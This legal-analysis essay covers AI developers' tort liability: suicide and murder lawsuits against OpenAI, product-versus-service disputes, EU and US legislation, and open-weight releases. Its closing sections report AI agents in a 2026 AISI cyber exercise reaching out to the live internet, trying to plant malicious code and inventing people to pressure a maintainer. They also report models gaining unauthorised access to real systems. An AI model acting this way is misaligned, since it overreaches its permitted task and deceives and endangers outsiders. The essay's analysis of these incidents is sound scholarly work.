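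A history of suicidal thoughts is not a defence in itself. Defendants generally have to take injured people as they are, so a driver who hits a frail pedestrian pays for all the injuries, including those a stronger person would have escaped. But the history is relevant to whether the product made any difference. The Raines' best evidence that it did is likely to be the conversations, particularly any in which Adam considered asking for help and the chatbot's reply made him less likely to do so.

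Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide, which they treated as the person's own intervening act. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their son before his death. The Supreme Court of California held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent the son's suicide or refer him to a professional. The court worried that such a duty would deter people from offering help. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot is more like a pastor than a psychiatric hospital. It could also argue that a developer facing liability might make its model end every conversation about despair, including those in which the model does some good.

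The comparison with *Nally* is useful to OpenAI, but the pastors in that case had not designed a product and sold it to the public. The claim against them was also mainly that they had done too little, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT made things worse.

Shared fault might lower the damages even if OpenAI loses on everything else. A jury would compare Adam's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person of his age and experience. Some American courts refuse to reduce damages when the defendant had a duty to protect the person from self-harm, as a psychiatric hospital does. They reason that the duty exists because the patient can't protect himself. If a court held that OpenAI had taken on such a duty by building safeguards for suicidal users, the shared-fault argument would be much weaker. Such a ruling would extend the law considerably.

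### Weighing a safeguard

Under California's risk-benefit test, a great deal depends on what a better safeguard would have cost. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose a developer expects its chatbot to contribute to 8 serious injuries a year, which a court values at $2 million each. A safeguard would detect conversations about self-harm, interrupt them and offer a human counsellor. It would cost $4 million a year and prevent half the injuries. Since it would prevent $8 million of harm a year, twice its cost, a design without it looks defective.

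But the safeguard also interrupts 1 million people a year who were in no danger, such as novelists, nurses and students writing about *Hamlet*. If each interruption costs the user $5 in lost time and annoyance, the total cost rises to $9 million. That is more than the $8 million saved, so the same design now passes the test.

But the developer might have other options. Suppose a narrower safeguard checks the whole conversation before it interrupts. It costs $5 million to run and prevents only 3 injuries, but it wrongly interrupts just 100,000 people.

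| | Safeguard, ignoring its mistakes | Safeguard, counting its mistakes | Narrower safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $4m | $4m | $5m |
| Cost of wrongful interruptions | not counted | $5m | $0.5m |
| Total cost | $4m | $9m | $5.5m |
| Injuries prevented | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Value of injuries prevented | $8m | $8m | $6m |
| Net benefit | $4m | −$1m | $0.5m |

To defend its design, the developer has to show that no reasonable alternative would have been better. Showing that the broader safeguard would have done more harm than good isn't enough, because the narrower one is worth having.

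The result also depends heavily on the estimates. If each interruption cost $4 instead of $5, the broader safeguard would break even. If the 4 injuries prevented were deaths, and the court valued each life at more than $13 million, as the US Department of Transportation does, the benefit would exceed $52 million, far more than the cost of the interruptions. The developer has most of the data behind these estimates, which is a good reason for California to make it carry the burden of proof.

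The calculation leaves out some considerations. The people who lose $5 are not the people who die, and adding their losses together hides this. Many of those at risk may be children, and a developer might be able to give them stronger protection without interrupting adults. An interruption might itself harm some people, if they stop talking to the chatbot and have nobody else to talk to. The calculation also excludes any profit the developer makes by keeping people in conversation longer. A court could reasonably refuse to count the loss of that profit as a cost of the safeguard, because users lose nothing of value when they spend less time on an app that is harming them.

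### Whether a chatbot is a product

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. If it is a service, the strict liability claims fail and a claimant has to prove negligence.

The leading decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for creating and talking to fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including the claims for wrongful death and unfair trade practices, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

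Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service. The lawyers Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) explain in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. Under this approach, a product liability claim could rest on a missing age check but not on a character's opinion about death. The claim against Google, which Garcia said had supplied a component, also survived.

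The distinction between design and expression is easier to apply to an app's features than to a language model. A chatbot's tendency to agree with a distressed user results from how the developer trained it, but it also appears in the words of each reply, which nobody wrote individually. A court could therefore treat the same conversation as the result of a design choice or as expression.

Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* reads it as part of a trend in which courts now ask whether a particular feature works like the parts and safety mechanisms that product law already covers, rather than whether software in general is a product. Both readings have some basis. The judge did rule on the question,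 but as AI Laws points out, the ruling came at a stage when a court decides only whether a claim is legally sufficient. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other judges. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no appeals court will review it.

The coordinated cases against OpenAI in California may provide a more authoritative answer. In February 2026 a judge joined *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits as JCCP 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order also paused disputes over the claims' legal sufficiency until a new judge took over. The lawyers who asked the court to join the cases describe the same design features as the Raines do, and argue that these features foster psychological dependency.

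As of 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI were before Judge Ethan Schulman, and a central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law, the group representing him, filed his case and two others in October (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

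The title of the proceedings uses the word "product" for ChatGPT, but OpenAI's filings describe it as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI made a similar argument to a federal court in Florida about lawsuits over a mass shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In a case over another suicide, Google argued that product liability is unsuited to chatbots' changing output, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

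Earlier lawsuits against social media companies support both sides. National Law Review reports that a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge examined each contested feature separately and let some claims continue. The feature-by-feature approach seems better suited to chatbots. A ChatGPT subscription is much like a service, but OpenAI supplies the same model to millions of people without adapting it for each one by hand, and the court in *Greenman* imposed strict liability because makers of mass-produced goods can anticipate dangers that their customers can't.

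Developers might also argue that they can't offer a safer design because they don't understand the existing one, but a safer design need not depend on that understanding. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows exactly why a generative AI system picks one word instead of another, or why it sometimes gets things wrong. This would make it difficult to trace a sentence to an engineer's decision. A developer can still add a break after several hours of conversation, check users' ages or alert a human reviewer, and measure whether harmful replies become rarer.

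### The EU's new directive

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still deciding. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products already on sale by then generally stay under the 1985 rules. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person usually can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as possible.

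A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The directive's preamble gives the behaviour of children as an example, and adds that a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. So a developer could not defeat a claim like the Raines' just by pointing to a rule against self-harm or an age limit in its terms.

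The directive also tries to correct the imbalance in information between the claimant and the company. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions. Without these rules, the man in hospital might be unable to bring a claim, since he can't test the model himself.

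The directive still bars companies from contracting out of liability, so a $100 cap would have no effect on such a claim. The company remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party contributed to the harm. But a court can reduce or refuse damages if the injured person was also at fault.

The EU's Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect some developers of open-weight models. A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the member state has removed this defence.

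The directive's preamble also excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a health tip in an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed it had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was unrelated to the physical newspaper. The court has not ruled on whether the same reasoning covers a wrong dose from a chatbot. A developer could argue that it does, but the cases are probably different because the chatbot's software produced the error, while the newspaper only carried it.

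### Two American proposals

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican), would classify AI systems as products under federal law. People injured by an AI system could sue its developer in federal court on grounds including defective design and inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would forbid developers to use terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability, and states could still pass stronger laws. Congress has not passed it. In October 2026, several senators of both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

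The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, has proposed a model bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It covers only general-purpose models that could cause death, serious injury or similar harm if nobody controlled them. The developer would count as the manufacturer, and courts would treat harmful output as the product of the model whether or not anyone had foreseen it. That would avoid the difficult distinction in *Garcia* between the design of an app and the ideas in it, though it might invite a free speech challenge.

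The two bills differ most in how they treat deployers. The AI LEAD Act concentrates liability on the developer unless the deployer has changed or misused the system. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped cause the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. That company could then recover a share from the others, based on how much each contributed to the harm and what each knew. If the start-up with the health app went bankrupt, its patients could still collect from the developer.

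The model bill would also void any clause that makes deployers or distributors indemnify the developer. The institute argues that developers use such clauses to shift liability onto companies with little ability to test or correct the model. Voiding them would undo much of what developers' business terms now achieve. The bill would also void terms that waive or limit users' claims or decide in advance where users can bring those claims, although a federal statute protecting arbitration agreements might override the provision on where claims can be brought.

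To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider, among other factors, whether the developer assessed foreseeable misuse, whether its safeguards could withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, and whether its tests were rigorous and independent enough. A control that exists on paper but is impractical to use would not be enough to clear the developer. For example, the developer could not rely on checks by a recruiter who has to approve four hundred scores in one morning.

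The bill may go too far with open-weight models. A developer would stop being the manufacturer only if somebody else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and if that alteration was the main legal cause of the harm. An alteration would not count if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make it possible. Almost any change to an open-weight model is foreseeable in that sense, including the deliberate removal of its safeguards. Developers might respond by releasing fewer open models. The bill's factors do not directly account for the loss this would cause researchers and small firms.

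### Whether liability discourages developers from looking for risks

All these proposals assume that liability makes developers more careful. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that liability can also discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that discovers a danger creates documents that a claimant can later show to a jury, and it can avoid creating them by not looking. This is especially worrying in AI because society depends heavily on developers to find out what their models might do.

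*Raine* shows how this could happen. Some of the family's most striking evidence is that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages. If OpenAI had not monitored conversations for self-harm, the Raines would have had less to show a jury, even though the product would have been no safer. California adds to the problem in strict liability cases, because its courts let juries hear about safety improvements a company made after an injury. The state's supreme court has argued that this rule would hardly stop a large manufacturer from fixing a product, since leaving it unfixed would lead to many more claims.

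One reply is that ignorance is a poor defence in product law. A maker has to warn about risks it could have known about, and in a negligence case a jury can find that a reasonable company would have run more tests. The Future of Life Institute's bill makes this explicit. Courts would consider how thoroughly a developer had tested its model. Developers would have to keep their safety records for at least six years, and if records were missing, a court could infer that they would have counted against the developer. The EU's presumptions work similarly.

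These rules give developers good reason to test for known dangers. They work less well for dangers that nobody has yet described, because a court can't easily find that a reasonable developer would have looked for them. Ramakrishnan worries most about these dangers. A developer that investigates them and publishes its findings may help future claimants, whereas a court might never notice if the developer didn't investigate.

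Ramakrishnan would base developers' liability mainly on negligence instead of product law. Negligence applies to activities that product law covers poorly, such as releasing a model's weights for free or using a model only inside the company that built it. It also takes more account of a technology's benefits to people other than its buyers. Courts would borrow one idea from product law, the malfunction doctrine, under which the way a product failed can be evidence of a defect. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the claimant could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

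To make up for the missing incentive, the article proposes regulation in advance, giving officials or neutral experts the power to make sure that developers investigate risks properly. This is the most convincing part of the argument, because an inspector can require a test before anyone is hurt, which a court usually can't do. But it depends on a regulator with enough expertise and staff. Until legislatures create one, liability is the main pressure on developers apart from their own policies and reputations.

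Legislatures could also protect some safety research from use in court. American law already does this for certain reports that hospitals make about their own mistakes, so that staff will report errors honestly. A similar rule might encourage AI developers to test more and be more candid. It would have to be narrow, because families like the Raines depend on developers' internal records to prove their claims, and a company could otherwise label anything embarrassing as research.

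## Crimes by users and unrequested acts by AI agents

The Raines sued over harm to a user. When a user harms somebody else, the developer can argue that the user chose to commit the crime and that the developer is therefore not responsible. Lawyers call such a crime an intervening act, meaning conduct by another person that comes between the maker's act and the harm and may end the maker's liability. The victim has usually never used the model, so the developer cannot blame the victim's misuse or rely on terms the victim accepted.

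### When an intervening act ends liability

Suppose a shop sells a man a hammer and he attacks his neighbour with it. The sale helped cause the injury, but no court would hold the shop liable. The man deliberately chose to attack, and selling hammers isn't careless just because a few buyers are violent.

An intervening act is most likely to end a defendant's liability when it is deliberate, independent of the defendant's conduct, and not the risk that made that conduct careless. If a security guard falls asleep and a burglar breaks in, the burglar's choice doesn't relieve the security firm of liability, because the guard was there to stop burglars. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, applies this rule to deliberate crimes as well as accidents.

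In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Supreme Court of Florida held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. The shooting was deliberate, but selling a gun to someone drunk is careless precisely because they may shoot somebody.

A defendant can also encourage the act that does the harm. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him, and one forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The state's supreme court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had made reckless driving likely. The teenager had not meant to hurt anyone, so the case is weaker authority where a user commits murder.

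### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that a student, Phoenix Ikner, used information from ChatGPT to plan the attack. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reported that Ikner had pleaded not guilty to murder and that Florida's attorney general had announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

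Joshi alleges that ChatGPT should have refused to take part in the conversations and should have alerted a person who could decide whether to call the police. She says the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to see that the user was planning an attack. The family also alleges that ChatGPT could recall his hundreds of earlier conversations, CyberScoop reported.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A spokesman told Martin that ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions with information that could be found broadly" in public sources and did not encourage illegal activity.

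OpenAI's argument about warning is strong. American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect strangers from a third person's crimes. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires a therapist to take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A Florida appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, although the state's legislature has since required psychiatrists to report some specific threats to the police. OpenAI has a continuing relationship with its users, but not a clinical one, and a court would have to extend the law considerably to impose the same duty.

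Joshi also claims that ChatGPT's answers helped the gunman, and the lack of a duty to warn doesn't defeat that claim. A passer-by may have no duty to stop a burglary, but he can still be liable for carelessly handing the burglar a ladder. Because this claim concerns what OpenAI's product did, OpenAI needs its other argument, that it could not have known.

Whether OpenAI could have known depends partly on what counts as knowledge. Perhaps no employee read the conversations, but the company's software processed every message. A question about when the student union is busiest is ordinary on its own, but much less so from someone who has already asked about mass shootings, and a product that can recall earlier conversations has access to both questions. OpenAI also can't win merely by showing that nobody checked if a reasonable company would have checked.

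Dangerous users are hard to identify because very few of the people who ask worrying questions are dangerous. Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot about guns in a month, 10 of them are planning an attack, and a detector catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people, or more than 1,100 for each attacker it finds. A developer that reported everyone flagged would send the police to many harmless people, such as hunters and crime novelists.

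The developer has less drastic options. It could have the model decline further questions of that kind, which would barely inconvenience most of the 10,000. It could also have trained staff read the flagged conversations before anyone calls the police. At 20 conversations an hour, this would take about 500 hours a month, or roughly three full-time employees. The main drawback would be the loss of privacy, since nearly all the conversations they read would be innocent. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its staff were already reviewing conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and that it might refer imminent threats to the police. This suggests that review is practical now, but not necessarily that it would have caught this user four months earlier.

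The public availability of the information helps OpenAI on causation, because a refusal might not have prevented anything if the gunman could have found the same facts elsewhere in a few minutes. It helps less on whether OpenAI took enough care. A librarian who has heard a patron talk about killing people shouldn't go on to answer his questions about crowds, even if he could find the answers in the library's books.

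### The Soelberg lawsuits

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut on 5 August 2025, after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court that December. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, filed a federal suit later that month. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Lyons alleges that the chatbot told Soelberg he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the chatbot's tendency to agree with users and its memory of earlier conversations deepened his psychosis.

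OpenAI says that its product supplied only facts in the Florida case, but the plaintiffs in the Soelberg cases say that it supplied a reason to kill, which makes it harder to call the killing independent. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by Hart and Tony Honoré, argues that a later act usually breaks the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed. Soelberg may have acted deliberately, but he was not informed if he believed that his mother was trying to kill him. Similarly, a man who uses false stories to convince a friend that a neighbour is about to murder the friend can't claim that he had nothing to do with the friend's attack on the neighbour.

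OpenAI could reply that it never meant to deceive anyone, and that Soelberg was ill before the conversations began. Lyons herself describes the chatbot's delusional world as one he was "more than ready to believe". His illness doesn't excuse a product that makes such beliefs worse, but he might have come to the same belief without ChatGPT. The order of events in the transcripts could therefore matter a great deal. ChatGPT probably had a large effect if Soelberg trusted his mother until it suggested that she was part of a plot, but it may have had little if he already feared her when he first mentioned her.

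A product can influence how someone commits a crime as well as why. Someone who has already decided to attack does more harm if he gets good advice. The adviser is then more responsible for the additional harm than for the decision to attack, although a court may find the two nearly impossible to separate. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, a lawsuit over a murder plot in North Carolina alleges both kinds of influence: that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband, and that it then drew up a "personalized plan" for killing him.

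So far the Soelberg litigation has produced a procedural ruling. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case, arguing that it largely overlapped with the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. A federal court may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective, whether it caused either death, or whether the killing was an intervening act.

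Seeborg's reasoning does point to a difference between the two suits. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew or should have known about, and he observed that the risk of a user attacking someone else may differ from the risk of suicide. A jury could therefore find that OpenAI should have warned about one but not the other. For example, the 377 messages that OpenAI's systems flagged in *Raine* concerned self-harm, so they are weak evidence that it expected users to kill their relatives.

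### The White House framework

Congress could take many of these disputes out of state courts. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which recommends that Congress override many state laws on AI. According to Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, one recommendation would bar states from holding a developer responsible for someone else's illegal use of its model. States could still enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

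The framework is a proposal, and its limits are vague. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) describes the recommendation as a limit on state penalties that would break the chain of liability between the developer and a user's bad acts without granting full immunity. It is unclear, for instance, whether penalties would include damages awarded to a victim or only fines and similar punishments.

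The best argument for the shield is that someone who uses a chatbot to plan a robbery is responsible for the robbery, and the developer usually cannot tell the robber's questions from a novelist's. If 50 states could each punish the developer for failing to tell them apart, its safest course would be to refuse to answer either one. Supporters also argue that open-ended liability would make AI too expensive to build in the United States and drive development to countries with weaker rules, according to The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*. Americans might then use models built with less oversight.

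Critics reply that developers have little financial reason to make their products safer if they never pay for the harm. They also fear that a federal law designed to limit liability would replace stronger protection in states such as Colorado and Illinois. Criminals can rarely pay for the harm themselves. A gunman in prison has no money to support a victim's children, so if he is the only possible defendant, the family usually gets nothing. The shield would therefore move most of the cost to victims and very little to the people who committed the crimes, though this doesn't prove that the developer should pay.

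It is also hard to tell whether a state is punishing a developer for its own design or for a user's crime. Tran's example of a clear design duty is California's SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis. An operator without a protocol has broken the law whatever its users do. But if a state required developers to keep monitoring how people use their models and to adapt the safeguards as patterns change, a developer could argue that it was being penalised for its users' conduct. Tran expects state legislatures to respond by writing narrower duties that are easier to defend, which might make the laws clearer or leave newer dangers uncovered.

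The shield could produce a strange result in the Soelberg lawsuits. Soelberg committed a crime by killing his mother, so the shield might protect OpenAI from her estate's claim, even though she had nothing to do with ChatGPT as far as the complaints show. His own estate could probably continue its claim, because his suicide was not a third party's unlawful use of the model.

Congress may not adopt the framework in this form. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft bill two days before the framework came out. Her bill would also override most state AI laws, but it would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent harm.

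### Gun makers and social media companies

Congress has shielded an industry from liability for its customers' crimes before. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over the criminal misuse of their products. It allows some claims about design defects, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, the Act treats that act as the sole legal cause of the injury, however foreseeable the crime was.

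The Act has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break the laws on selling or marketing guns. Mexico relied on that exception to sue American gun companies, which it accused of helping dealers supply the drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Mexico had to show that the companies aided and abetted illegal sales, which means taking part in them and wanting them to succeed. It showed at most that the companies knew some dealers broke the law and did too little about it.

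*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) applied a similar standard to social media. The family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook because the group had used their services to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. The companies had given the group the same service as everyone else, and their recommendation systems treated its posts like any other content. The court also found no general duty for communications companies to cut off customers who use their services for crime.

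These decisions would be a serious obstacle to anyone who accused OpenAI of aiding and abetting a murder. They matter much less to a claim of negligence or defective design, because neither requires the company to have wanted the crime to happen. Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting only because the 2005 Act barred its simpler claims, and no similar law protects AI developers.

The facts also differ. Twitter carried messages that terrorists had written, whereas ChatGPT writes its own replies to users. A developer that hosts its own model receives each request before the model answers and can refuse it, but a gun maker never learns who has bought a particular pistol or what they mean to do with it, and can't stop it from firing.

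A hosted chatbot therefore seems closer to a gun shop than to a gun maker. A shop deals with each customer directly and can turn away someone who is drunk, like the customer in *Kitchen*, or who talks about revenge. Even the 2005 Act lets victims sue a seller who supplies a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it and hurt people. A liability shield for AI developers, if modelled on gun law, would need a similar exception for a developer whose model keeps helping a user who has given clear signs of danger.

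The comparison is limited because a shop assistant sees a few dozen customers a day, while a chatbot answers hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would object if the developer examined them as carefully as a gun dealer should. The duty would have to depend on what a reasonable developer of that size could detect, so that it doesn't reward developers for choosing not to monitor.

### Open-weight models

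Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer see or refuse requests, so its position is much like the gun maker's. Holding the developer liable for failing to notice a particular killer would make no sense.

However, a company that hosts an open-weight model for its own customers can monitor their requests and refuse them, even though it didn't train the model, so the gun shop's duties should pass to it. When someone runs the model on their own computer, nobody else can monitor or refuse their requests.

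The developer's responsibility therefore depends mainly on its decision to release the weights. A developer should be able to release a model that gives criminals little more information than a library would. Its case for release is much weaker if its own tests show that the model gives unskilled people a dangerous ability they could not easily get elsewhere, and that a few hours of work would remove the safeguards. The release would then be careless because it risked the kind of crime the user committed. Holding developers liable for every crime that involves a downloaded model would go much too far, and would probably end open releases by any company with money to lose.

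### When nobody ordered the harm

In the cases so far, a user chose to hurt someone. An AI agent can also act against people nobody asked it to target. This happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Agents in a cybersecurity exercise had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet.

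Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI recorded, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented it.

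The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise appear impossible to solve without going outside it. But some agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed. No one had told them to deceive anybody, or specifically told them not to.

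AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the incident. It had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time. Its security team noticed only when data left through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

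Anthropic's emphasis changed over the same period. It first stressed the need for a broader conversation about how to test agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examined what the incident revealed about the model. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). So the tester accepted responsibility for the environment, while the developer treated the conduct as a fault in its model.

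A mistaken belief that the people were part of the simulation can't explain all of the model's behaviour, so it would be wrong to blame only AISI's set-up. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the exercise in simulated copies. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

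Responsibility was divided differently in four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the model was told it had no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had connected it. A tester who gives a model false information about where it is working bears more of the responsibility for what follows. Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only later, so even a developer that looks for such conduct can overlook it.

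### Why blaming the user fails

Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged a hospital's computers. Anthropic could not argue that a user had chosen the attack, because AISI had asked only for a piece of data on a simulated network. The only act between the developer and the harm that looked deliberate would be the model's. The model is not a legal person, so it can't take over responsibility as a murderer can, which leaves the developer and whoever was running the agent as the parties who could be held responsible.

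In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had given a grieving passenger the wrong rules for a discounted fare. The Canadian tribunal hearing the case took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

California has a similar rule in its civil code. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They keep their other defences and may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault.

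AB 316 removes one defence but does not make anybody liable. The hospital would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and Anthropic could still argue that it had no reason to expect a model to invent people and put pressure on a stranger. That argument might have worked for this incident, because AISI wrote in its August report that it had never seen such behaviour so clearly in the real world. It will be much harder to make in future, now that AISI and Anthropic have both published what happened.

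The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The liability rule fits the UK incident better than a rule about misuse does. But developers might pay for harm caused mostly by a customer's carelessness, unless courts could divide the loss.

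Some senators from both parties want users as well as makers to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. They argue, according to Law360, that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Civil liability could well do so, but criminal liability is a poor fit because serious crimes usually require intent or at least recklessness, and in an incident like AISI's nobody intended an attack. Criminal liability would make more sense for a company that knew its agents behaved this way and released them without any precautions.

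### What the party running an agent still owes

A user who didn't order an attack may still have been careless. Whoever runs an agent decides what it can access, what it is for and how closely anyone watches it. They should give it only the access it needs, state what is off limits, be able to stop it, and tell the people it affects if something goes wrong. AISI, for example, now requires staff to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

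These duties should be heavier for anyone who switches off a safeguard, because they become responsible for preventing the harm it was meant to prevent. AISI had a security team and knew that the filters were off. It said that instructions against deceiving outsiders had not seemed necessary before, because developers train their models to behave well. Relying on that training was reasonable at the time, and it shows how much a careful operator's precautions depend on what the developer has disclosed.

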